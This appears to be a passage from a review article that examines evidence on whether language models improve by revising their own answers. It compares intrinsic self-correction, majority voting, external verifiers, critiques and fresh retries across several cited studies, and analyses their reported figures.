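| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
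| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every row. Some of the losses are small enough to be noise, since one point on 200 questions is only two questions, but the drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 on both datasets are too large for that. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

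The prompt for GPT-3.5 included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. The default prompt for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 instead included a statement that the answer might be correct or incorrect. Huang and colleagues also tried two other wordings on these two models, but no wording raised accuracy. The mildest wording, an instruction to verify the answer and explain, reduced Llama-2's first-round accuracy loss on GSM8K from 18.5 points to 4 but increased its loss on CommonSenseQA.

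### Where the earlier gains had come from

Kim and colleagues and Shinn and colleagues both reported large gains from self-correction in 2023. Their software compared each answer with the known solution and stopped revising once the answer was right. It therefore never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas without the rule it fell to 38.1% on the same questions.

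Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, and the stopping rule allowed two revisions. A first guess among the four remaining options would be right a quarter of the time, and a second guess among the last three would be right a third of the time. Together these guesses would correct half of the 24.2% of answers that started wrong, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

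Other gains disappeared when the methods being compared used the same number of responses. In multi-agent debate, a method from Du and colleagues (2023), several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all of GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. One round of debate used six responses per question and scored 83.2%. The original comparison was with a majority vote over three responses, which scored 82.5%, but a vote over six scored 85.3%. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

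A weak first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text must include all of them, while the feedback step asked the model to look for missing ones. In the original results, revision raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, and coverage reached 81.8% without any revision. Revising those better drafts with the original feedback prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

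### Which tasks gain with newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on several kinds of task. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x1 or x15 or not x19", holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. The other tests included BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers academic subjects at expert level.

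For SAT, a single second prompt told the model to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier, check the clauses one by one, and give a corrected assignment if any failed. On BBEH, critique and rewriting were separate steps. The critic prompt told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, to flag only specific mistakes it could identify, and to report if it found none. The HLE critic prompt told the model to look for logical flaws, calculation errors and false assumptions, and did not mention that there might be none.

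The published counts make it possible to work out the right-to-wrong rate ("spoiled" in the table) and the wrong-to-right rate ("repaired").

| Model | SAT before → after (%) | Spoiled (%) | Repaired (%) | HLE before → after (%) | Spoiled (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 6 | 50 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 63 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0 | 74 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77 | 12 |
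| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.5 | 68 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 63 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.7 | 58 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 0 | 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27 | 16 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

Accuracy rose in every row on both tests. On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 right answers and corrected 22 wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because it started with so few right answers. At an initial accuracy of 50%, the same rates of loss and correction would have cut its accuracy to about 18%.

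The gains on HLE are therefore weak evidence that the models found their mistakes. If a model starts with 10% of multiple-choice answers right, replacing every answer with a random different option would raise its accuracy as long as each question had fewer than ten options. The critic prompt may also have contributed to models changing right answers to wrong ones, because it gave them no obvious way to approve an answer. On BBEH, where the prompt did allow approval, the models changed between 0.5% and 38% of their right answers to wrong ones.

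BBEH results depended on the answer format. On short-answer tasks, accuracy rose for all five models, by between 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.7 points for DeepSeek. On multiple-choice tasks, it rose significantly for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite, hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro, and fell slightly for Mistral and Claude Haiku.

Averaged over the five models, scores rose on 19 of the 23 BBEH tasks. The largest gains were 16.2 points on zebra puzzles (working out who owns what from a list of clues), 13.4 on working out who is lying, and 12.7 on calculations with times. Scores fell on the other four tasks, by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, 3.4 on detecting sarcasm, 2.5 on sports questions and 2.1 on geometric shapes. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how much reasoning each task requires and how easily an answer can be checked. Both ratings correlated with the average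 gain (0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking).

However, differences between the prompts could also explain this pattern. The first BBEH prompt instructed the model to act as a short-answer or multiple-choice "engine", whereas the rewriting prompt allowed it to think step by step. Written reasoning helps with problems like zebra puzzles and time calculations even without revision, so part of the gain may come from reasoning that a better first prompt would have produced. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The objection is weaker for SAT, where the first prompt instructed the model to analyse the formula, and doesn't apply to HLE, where the first prompt instructed it to give detailed reasoning. None of the tests compared revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

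The study also covered three word games, which often have no single right move. Revision helped Gemini Flash Lite most at Wordle, where its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Four of the five models changed their clue between 38% and 85% of the time after reviewing it, and all four improved. Claude Haiku changed its clue 98.7% of the time, so it was not using the review to separate good clues from bad ones, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

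### A review turn with frontier models

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on engineering decisions. Each model had to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models. It could read the code and output of a simulator that recommended one design but contained a deliberately planted flaw. The 58 problems came in pairs with the same flaw and the same recommendation, which was right despite the flaw in one problem and wrong in the other. A model therefore couldn't solve both by always trusting the simulator or always rejecting it.

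After choosing, the model was asked to review its choice and name any important limitation of the simulator. It received no new evidence and no hint about whether its choice was right. Each model went through every problem three times, for 174 choices in all.

| Model | Right at first | Corrected in review | New errors | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
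| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 | 4 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| All 13 models | 1,307 | 179 | 50 | 1,436 |

After review, 12 of the 13 models had more right choices than they started with, and the other had one fewer. The size of the benefit varied. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra at first accepted nearly every recommendation from the simulator, and review led both to reject more of them. All of their corrections came from rejecting bad recommendations, and all of their new errors came from rejecting good ones. Sol made three times as many corrections as new errors, while Terra made about as many of each.

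The models could open files during the review that they had skipped before, so the experiment doesn't test self-revision alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the flawed part of the code in 4% of conversations before its first choice, and in 80% by the end. Its corrections may have come more from reading the code than from reconsidering its answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had read that code before their first choice in every conversation, so their results are better evidence for self-revision. Together they corrected 28 choices and introduced two errors. Nearly all of their corrections restored a sound recommendation they had at first rejected.

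Hwang and colleagues also moved part of the review earlier by telling three models to read the code and compare it with the specification before making their first choice. GPT-5.6 Sol then identified the flaw in 166 conversations instead of 112, but its final score rose only from 110 to 119. It solved 25 more of the problems with a bad recommendation and 16 fewer of those with a good one. The instruction may have suggested that something was wrong. Across all 13 models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. A model that finds a real fault therefore also has to work out whether the fault changes the answer.

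### Revising many samples before a vote

The method in *Refining Over Resampling* starts with eight independent solutions. Over four rounds, the model continues or rewrites each solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight results decides the final answer.

On five sets of mathematics problems, this method beat a plain vote over eight samples by an average of 4.5 to 12.5 points for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It also beat best-of-8 selection with a reward model by 1.6 to 10.7 points. But these comparisons use equal numbers of samples, and the method needs much more computation per sample. Each revised solution takes 13 calls to the model (one for the first draft and three in each of four rounds), so the method makes 104 calls per question and the plain vote makes eight. The paper reports the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation and acknowledges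 that this is not a comparison at equal computation. A vote over about 100 samples might have narrowed the gap, although the paper found that larger samples mostly repeated the same few lines of reasoning.

The paper also reports results without critiques, where the model corrects each solution after seeing only that solution. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, the plain vote scored 29.4%, revision without critiques 55.6%, and the full method 58.0%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Olympiad problems, the scores were 39.5%, 44.9% and 47.2%. Most of the gain in both cases came from repeated rewriting. Critiques added 2.4 and 2.3 percentage points, which might partly reflect the additional computation.

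Individual critiques could be quite poor. In a geometry problem that the paper presents as a success, one solution gave the correct angle of 28° in every round, although some of its reasoning was faulty. Its second-round critique included a right angle that did not exist and proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make x negative. The model did not use the equation and rewrote the argument. Another solution had the right answer after the second and third rounds but a wrong one after the fourth, and the critique did not identify the error. Five of the eight solutions ended at 28°, so the vote still gave the right answer.

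### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, and calls this the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox". Three older models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then reviewed the solutions they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of the problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5, which solved 66%, corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku, which solved 70%, corrected 43 of 148 (29%).

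The difference could easily be chance. If DeepSeek repaired errors at the weaker models' combined rate of 28%, it would repair about eight out of 30 on average, and five or fewer about one time in eight.

Li explains the pattern with an "Error Depth Hypothesis", under which strong models seldom make arithmetic errors, so their remaining errors are mostly misreadings and faulty logic, which are harder to fix. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own mistakes, and DeepSeek's percentages (44, 33 and 22) are possible with a sample of nine errors but not with 30. Claude's results also fit the hypothesis poorly, because it had the highest repair rate even though only 37% of its errors were in calculation.

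A stronger model can repair a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one even if both make the same kinds of error. Suppose 5% of the problems are impossible for both models, and on the rest the strong model succeeds 99% of the time and the weak one 70%. Their overall accuracies are then about 94% and 67%. Suppose also that revising is just another independent attempt. The strong model then repairs only 16% of its errors, because most of them are on the impossible problems, while the weak model repairs 60%. This happens even though the strong model is at least as good on every problem. Li tested each model on its own errors, which can't separate this effect from a real difference in the ability to revise. An experiment would have to compare the models on the same problems to do that.

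Other results in the paper suggest that the repairs were often fresh attempts. When asked whether its wrong solutions were correct, Claude recognised only 10% of them as wrong, yet it repaired 29% when asked to verify and correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% as wrong and repaired 27%. The 82% is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether revision would have raised or lowered overall accuracy. Over three rounds, the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude rose to 68% and 61%, but revision had no right answers to spoil, so these figures have the same flaw as the early studies that stopped revising once the model reached the known answer.

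The repair rate fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude when each model was told where it thought its error was. The abstract says these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with them and five without.

The paradox does not hold in the newer experiments. In the review by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra made the best first choices and also had the highest repair rate. It corrected 14 of its 21 wrong choices (67%), compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. However, 20 of those 21 errors were rejections of sound recommendations, which are not deep errors. The results of Stav and colleagues are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest repair rate of the five models on BBEH's short-answer tasks (about 9%) but the second highest on its multiple-choice tasks (25%). The kind of errors that remain seems to matter more than the model's strength.

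### Re-checking inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and much of it is re-checking. A model may reach a result, write something like "wait, let me verify", and work through the problem again. If the model already revises its work this way, a separate review afterwards should add less. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Gemini Pro's small gains.

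*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what such re-checks do in eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. It compared each candidate answer a model stated with the one before. More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where re-checking would be more useful.

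These percentages understate the value of re-checking in two ways. They are rates per re-check, not per problem, and a model may re-check an answer several times. With five re-checks per problem, a 2% correction rate would mean one correction for every ten problems. The percentages also exclude any mistakes the model fixes before its first candidate answer.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined individual reasoning steps rather than candidate answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the solutions, and a larger model identified the steps that reflected on earlier reasoning and judged whether they merely affirmed it. In the paper's example, the last affirming step came after the smaller model had given the correct answer, so another check could only confirm the answer or make it worse.

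## Does feedback from outside the model work better?

External feedback usually raises accuracy much more than self-revision does. One possible reason is that a reliable verdict lets the software stop once the model gives a correct answer. Another is that a written critique may help the model write a better answer. Where an exact verifier exists, most of the gain has come from the verdict and the extra attempts. Critiques have added most when the critic had information that the model lacked.

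### Exact verifiers, with and without critiques

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it has to plan a series of moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with the names disguised; an action might be called "succumb", for example.

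In one condition, GPT-4 judged and criticised its own answers. In three others, a program judged them, and GPT-4 saw either the first error, all the errors, or only that its answer was wrong. These loops ran for up to 15 rounds, with all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt. In the last condition, GPT-4 got the original question again each time, without feedback or its earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

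| Accuracy on 100 problems each (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program, bare "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Program, same question up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
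| Program, same question up to 25 times | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

On three of the four tasks, asking the same question up to 25 times did better than any form of feedback. The comparison is reasonably fair despite the extra attempts, because a prompt without history is shorter and costs less. A majority vote over 15 answers was hardly better than a single attempt, so the gain depended on having a program that could identify a correct answer. Selecting answers this way is practical here because the program can check them without knowing the solution in advance.

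Blocksworld is the exception. Feedback that identified the first error, giving the move that could not be carried out and the condition it violated, raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 60% for feedback that said only "wrong" and 72% for 25 fresh attempts. Similar messages didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 could not use them once the words had lost their ordinary meaning.

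Self-critique failed mostly because the model rejected correct answers. In separate tests, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, but only 21% of correct Game of 24 answers and 15% of correct Blocksworld plans. It accepted 4% of correct colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones, so its approval did not indicate that a colouring was correct. Its critiques of colourings also referred to many connections that did not exist.

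Stechly and colleagues conclude that a language model should propose solutions and a reliable external program should judge them. That is good advice when such a program exists, but many problems don't have one, including most essays and legal questions.

### Critiques based on the marking criteria

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, such as whether the answer identifies the main point of a passage. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. In self-refinement, the model can revise its answer over five turns without hints. In guided refinement, it is told after each turn which items it failed.

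| Model | First answer (% passing) | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points from self-refinement, while most of the larger ones gained over 50 points from guided refinement. When the feedback covered only half of the checklist items, the models fixed those and made little progress on the rest. They could correct problems they were told about but were poor at finding them on their own.

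However, the guided feedback consists of the same items that determine the score. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can also reveal part of the expected answer. In another condition, models saw the full checklist during self-refinement but did not learn which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate reached 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's reached 48.2%. This suggests that roughly 70% of the advantage of guided refinement came from knowing the criteria, and the rest from feedback on the particular answer. Lee and colleagues did not show the models the checklist before their first attempt, so a better first prompt might have made much of the revision unnecessary, as in the word-inclusion task that Huang and colleagues reran.

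User feedback is less of a problem, because a user's complaint is not normally a marking scheme. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem in 95.6% of artificially corrupted responses with feedback and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed it in 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. On more natural data, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These results favour a second position, that an informative critique adds something beyond a verdict.

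### Critiques based on the right answer

If models failed only because they lacked information, they should be able to fix nearly all their wrong answers with help from a critic that knew the solution. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three Llama models and on Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the right answer, plus a worked solution if the dataset had one, and wrote advice that was not supposed to reveal the answer. Software masked the final answer if it appeared anyway. The tested model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

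The nine tasks were:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- graduate-level science questions (GPQA)
- multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro)
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA)
- five-digit multiplication, and a version of it that follows hexadecimal rules

Jiang and colleagues compared each model with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it acted on all the feedback it received. The target allows for some faulty feedback. Performance usually improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME shortfall is a handful of problems. Claude reached near-perfect accuracy on ordinary multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% on the hexadecimal version.

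They looked for an explanation and rejected several:

- **Too little variety.** Raising the temperature each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that repeated an earlier mistake helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.
- **Overconfidence.** The probability a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct that answer.
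- **Familiarity.** Models were not consistently worse at correcting answers about well-known subjects, as measured by visits to Wikipedia pages.
- **Difficulty.** The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little to do with whether a model stayed wrong, and different models got stuck on different questions.

Another model, o4-mini, read Claude's failed attempts and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to resistance to feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. But "resistance" covers both ignoring advice and trying to follow it but being unable to, and inability seems a more natural explanation for the hexadecimal results.

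Some of the advice also gave the model little to act on. In one example of resistance to feedback, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. GPT-4.1 mini advised it to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first, but offered no fact that pointed to a different crop. Scout answered "wheat" again, despite being told that this was wrong.

The results still suggest that critiques provide a further benefit. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with written advice and 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. Part of this gain may have come from advice that revealed some of the solution, since the software masked the final answer but not the intermediate steps. The GPQA scores also have the same weakness as the early CommonSenseQA results, because the loop stops when the model gives the right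 answer. With four options, a model that never repeated a choice would score 100% by its fourth attempt, though in practice models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

### Fixing the old answer or starting afresh

Repeated mistakes of this kind suggest that a model might do better if it couldn't see its old answer. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) built a method around this idea in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, first corrects a weaker model's mistakes on training questions. When the weaker model answers a new question, software retrieves the most relevant corrections, and the weaker model uses them to judge its answer. If it rejects the answer, it writes a new one without seeing the old one, but with the retrieved corrections still in the prompt.

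The most direct comparison of starting afresh with fixing the old answer used GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. The model scored 64.0% when it started afresh and 53.6% when it fixed its old answer. Both methods used the same imperfect verifier and the same stored corrections, so the difference is good evidence that starting afresh works better, at least for this older model on this task.

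The paper's broader comparisons are less informative because only the new method had access to the stronger model's corrections. Averaged over nine benchmarks, GPT-3.5 scored 69.9% with the new method and 61.0% with the best competing one. In another test, Li and colleagues randomly reversed a growing share of correct verdicts. Their method lost accuracy more slowly than two alternatives did, but this might be due to the corrections too.

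With the corrections in the prompt from the start, GPT-3.5 scored only 44.6% on GSM-Hard. This is puzzling because, when a perfect verifier identified its wrong answers, GPT-3.5 fixed 47% of them by starting afresh with the same kind of prompt. Both results can be true only if the corrections make GPT-3.5 fail more than half of the problems it would otherwise solve.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found a similar advantage for fresh attempts without any stored corrections. Small code models had up to eight attempts at each of 378 programming tasks, with tests as the verifier. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh each time. It solved 68.8% when it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong, and the same share when it also saw the test output. The version with test output still scored 12.2 points more than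 a single attempt, so using a single attempt as the baseline would have been misleading. The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as models improved, and at 7 billion parameters it was no longer statistically significant.

Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one 33% to 68% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% for those that didn't. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in small models that used software tools. Recording a failed command and its error message made these models more likely to issue the command again, mostly because the command's text was now in the prompt.

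### Separating the verdict from the critique

If only reliable verdicts matter, retrying with a critique should work no better than retrying without one, given the same verifier. To test this, an experiment should give every condition the same verifier and budget, and vary what the model sees: nothing from earlier attempts, the old answer with a bare verdict, the old answer with a critique of an unrelated answer (as a placebo), or the old answer with its real critique. A fifth condition, with the real critique but not the old answer, would separate the value of the advice from the harm of rereading a mistake.

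*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) comes close to this design. It used Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a program checks every step and reports errors. Two models each had four attempts at difficult problems they had already failed. The unrelated error messages came from other problems but were similar in type and length to the real ones.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved out of 137 |
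|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with failed proof and unrelated message | 27 | 12 |
| The same, with error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with unrelated message but no proof | 47 | 32 |

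When the prompt included the failed proof, the real error message helped Qwen far more than an unrelated one, so the message's content mattered. But the real message only made up for the harm of seeing the failed proof, and Qwen did no better than with a plain retry. Most of this recovery came from proofs written in an outdated version of Lean, where the message pointed to the obsolete syntax. DeepSeek-Prover didn't benefit from the messages.

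Repair did no better than starting afresh in longer runs either. On 11 problems per model, with up to 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it saw its failed proofs and their error messages and in 62.8% when it started afresh, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% when starting afresh, a gap too large to be due to chance.

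İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found much the same with code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed, the models solved 8 when they saw their failed code, 11 when they also saw generic text, and 26 when real test results replaced the generic text. Fresh attempts also solved 26, so the information in the test results helped, but no more than discarding the failed code did.

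These experiments used small models or, in Qwen's case, a mid-sized one with its reasoning mode switched off. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison on stronger models. Five models answered 30 specialist questions, each with a list of requirements. The researchers measured how many of the first answer's unmet requirements the best later attempt met.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired (%) |
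|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5 |
| Earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4 |
| Critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8 |
| Critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8 |

A critique without extra information helped no more than another attempt, but one informed by the requirements doubled the repair rate. This is strong evidence that critiques can do more than tell the model whether its answer is correct. As with RefineBench, though, including the requirements in the first prompt might have worked as well.

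Models don't always need a critic with extra information. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more when it saw its failed programs and a bare verdict than when it made independent attempts. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet could work out for itself why the code had failed. Two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, hardly benefited. Qwen resubmitted the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet never did. Seeing a failed attempt therefore doesn't harm every model, and a strong one may be able to diagnose its errors from a bare verdict.

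How much feedback helps also depends on the type of error. In *FMC* (2025), a model translated competition problems into a formal language. Error messages from the formal verifier led to four successful second attempts, compared with three when the model tried again without them. Feedback from a separate consistency check helped much more, raising overall accuracy by 10.52%.

Even an informative critique helps only if the model acts on it. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 842 revisions, and it judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% addressed none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing a business adviser that had to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 was told that it should have declined to answer. It kept answering in all five attempts and changed only the painting business it recommended.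 Revisions that addressed all of the feedback sometimes failed too, because they broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

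## Does generic self-revision hurt on physics problems?

In the experiment behind Pang and colleagues' claim, generic self-revision made the two stronger models less accurate but did not lower the weakest model's accuracy overall. In later experiments on physics and materials science, the effects were smaller, and some were gains. Checks that contained physics usually did better than generic checks, but often because they added information that the generic checks lacked.

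### The Physics Reasoner experiment

Pang and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 187 problems from SciBench, a benchmark drawn from college textbooks. There were three sets of problems: "fund" (73 from a general physics textbook), "thermo" (67 on thermodynamics) and "class" (47 on classical mechanics). The models wrote a short Python program for each problem, and its output counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference answer.

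Two generic methods then revised each program once. Self-correction used nearly the same "find problems with your answer" prompt as the 2023 test by Huang and colleagues. Self-Refine showed the model an example of a faulty program and its repair, then asked it to find the error in its own program. Physics Reasoner, the paper's proposed method, added a set of formulas and two physics checklists.

| Model | Method | fund (%) | thermo (%) | class (%) | Average (%) |
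|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Program only | 63.0 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 47.1 |
| | Self-correction | 24.7 | 25.4 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| | Self-Refine | 53.4 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 36.4 |
| | Physics Reasoner | 70.0 | 50.8 | 38.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Program only | 45.2 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 31.5 |
| | Self-correction | 34.3 | 20.9 | 14.9 | 23.4 |
| | Self-Refine | 30.1 | 26.9 | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| | Physics Reasoner | 50.7 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 35.4 |
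| GPT-3.5-turbo | Program only | 28.8 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| | Self-correction | 30.1 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| | Self-Refine | 30.1 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 21.5 |
| | Physics Reasoner | 38.4 | 25.4 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

Compared with a program alone, generic revision lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 cases, raised it in five and made no difference in two. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell the most. It solved 92 of the 187 problems with a program alone, 70 after Self-Refine and 44 after self-correction. Self-Refine helped GPT-3.5, which went from 36 problems solved to 42. Physics Reasoner raised GPT-4-turbo's total from 92 to 103, but on thermo, Llama 3 solved 20 problems with it and 23 with a program alone.

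The Self-Refine prompt may explain part of this pattern. It included the sentence "There is an error in the code above", which was true of about four in five of GPT-3.5's programs but only about half of GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-3.5 also started with about four wrong answers for every right one, so it could improve overall even if it fixed only a small share of its errors.

### Flip rates that don't match the accuracies

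Pang and colleagues also report that, on the fund problems, Self-Refine changed 26.0% of GPT-4-turbo's right answers to wrong ones and 8.7% of its wrong answers to right ones. These rates fit 50 right and 23 wrong first answers, with Self-Refine spoiling 13 and repairing two. That leaves 39 right out of 73, matching the reported 53.4%. But the program-only accuracy of 63.0% implies 46 right first answers, not 50. Self-Refine's first answers may have come from a different run.

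The figures for self-correction are further apart. The reported rates of 6.3% right-to-wrong and 0% wrong-to-right would take GPT-4-turbo from 63% to about 59%, but the reported accuracy is 24.7%, or 18 of 73 problems. To fall from 46 right answers to 18, the model would have had to change at least 61% of its right answers to wrong ones. Physics Reasoner's own rates, 3.9% and 16.7%, don't match any division of the 73 problems into right and wrong.

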